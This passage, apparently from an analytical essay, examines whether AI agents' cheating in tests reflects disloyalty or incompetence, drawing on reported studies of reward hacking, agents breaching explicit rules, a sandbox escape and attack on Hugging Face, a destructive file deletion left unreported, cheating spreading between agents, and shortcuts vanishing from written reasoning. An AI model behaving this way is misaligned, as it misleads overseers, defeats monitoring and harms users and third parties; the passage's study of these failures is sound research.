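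Some of the conduct that counts as cheating could reflect either disloyalty or incompetence. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If the agent knew the other team was using the file, it put the appearance of success ahead of what its users wanted, but if it didn't know, it may have been trying its best and lacked the competence to do the job properly.

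An average rate also doesn't show how consistent the cheating is. A model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs might cheat every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, or it might cheat in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The squared-error version of the Hot Mess measure would give an error-incoherence of 0 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The first model seems to have a specific weakness that its developer could look for, while the second looks accident-prone even if every cheat is deliberate.

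### Whether abler models cheat less

Gray Swan's ranking follows general capability loosely at best, whereas it should follow it closely if cheating were only a symptom of low ability. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than its earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra in general ability, even though Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Fable.

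The developer also seems to matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates, perhaps because they train their models harder against cheating. The ranking can't confirm this explanation, because newer models differ from older ones in both ability and training. Still, the ranking gives modest support to treating a tendency to cheat as distinct from ability, and so to defining the two separately.

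The rates also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found that the models took the shortcuts at rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. This range is narrower than Gray Swan's, but the two results do not contradict each other because the models and tasks differed. Neither set of figures measures a model's honesty in general.

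Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, they passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions. Scores can also understate a model's capability, so researchers look for deliberate underperformance, which Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers.

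Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. These instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. They did not make any model more skilled, so many of the models must already have been able to refrain from cheating. That does not prove they had been disloyal, because some may not have realised that an internet search was off limits until the new instructions said so. This excuse is much weaker for the eight models that still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions.

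These rates don't measure how much harm the cheating does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the consequences could grow as models improve, even if the cheating rate stays the same, because more capable models could find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Less skilled agents with the same aim would probably have failed to escape. A single incident can't show how the effects of intent and capability combine in general, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that more ability always improves the outcome by the same amount.

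### Whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule

The institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions. Since the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the figures as lower bounds.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in the UK's tests cheated. Some of their reasoning looks like evidence of a knowing breach. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These cases resemble the manager who knows she owes the owners another 200 hours and plays golf instead. When asked afterwards whether they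 had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. They may have been making excuses or applying the rules badly when judging themselves.

In other cases nobody knows what the agent believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an incident in which British researchers gave models access to the internet. The researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional scenario. A pilot who believes she is in a simulator might crash on purpose to see what happens. If the aeroplane is real, she has made a catastrophic mistake about the facts, but she did not want to kill anyone. To classify the agent's failure, the researchers would need to know its beliefs as well as its actions.

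An agent's conduct can also depend on what it has seen other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 per cent cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted.

An agent that sees a cheat learns how to do it and may also infer that it is allowed, so this result alone could reflect a gain in ability. Vaid therefore kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". Ability cannot explain the difference between those groups. It might explain why so many agents copied the rejected cheat, but the cheating also carried over to new work. On a different problem, with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70 per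 cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

Galoob and Leib hold that a loyal fiduciary's commitment must survive at least some changes in circumstances. By that standard, an agent that starts cheating when a teammate does was not very loyal to begin with, however well it behaved alone. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that cheating on minor tasks predicts trouble on important ones. Vaid's results suggest that it is also risky to infer good behavior from a low cheating rate in solitary tests, because the rate may rise once agents work in teams.

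### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and several of the findings above rely on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this evidence can become less reliable. During one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

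Training makes whatever it rewards more common, and here it rewarded reasoning that left shortcuts out, so the model need not have decided to hide anything. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 50 tasks out of 100 and mentions 45 of them. Of the 55 tasks in which it mentions no shortcut, 5 (9 per cent) involved one. If it mentions only 30, the figure is 20 out of 70 (29 per cent). Whether or not the model meant to hide them, its silence is then much weaker evidence to an investigator that it did the work properly.

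If a model writes that it will skip a check because nobody will notice, an investigator still has good reason to suspect its intent. A respectable explanation is weaker evidence, as when a lawyer explains why she never looked for a witness. Google's finding comes from one training run, so it does not show how often stated reasons mislead elsewhere.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Investigators may be able to examine a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity, which consists of numbers, into readable text. The company also reports finding an internal workspace that holds thoughts absent from the model's output.

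In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team is moving towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

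A reliable translation could help explain why the agent in the previous section overpaid for a phonograph. If the text mentioned a commission just before the agent chose the seller, that would suggest favouritism. If it never mentioned the cheaper offer, the agent had probably overlooked it.

A translation can also be wrong and still sound as plausible as a correct one. To find out how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know why a model acted as it did, perhaps because they gave it the motive themselves. Training a model to produce innocent translations might also repeat Google's accident, making the text look better without changing the behaviour.
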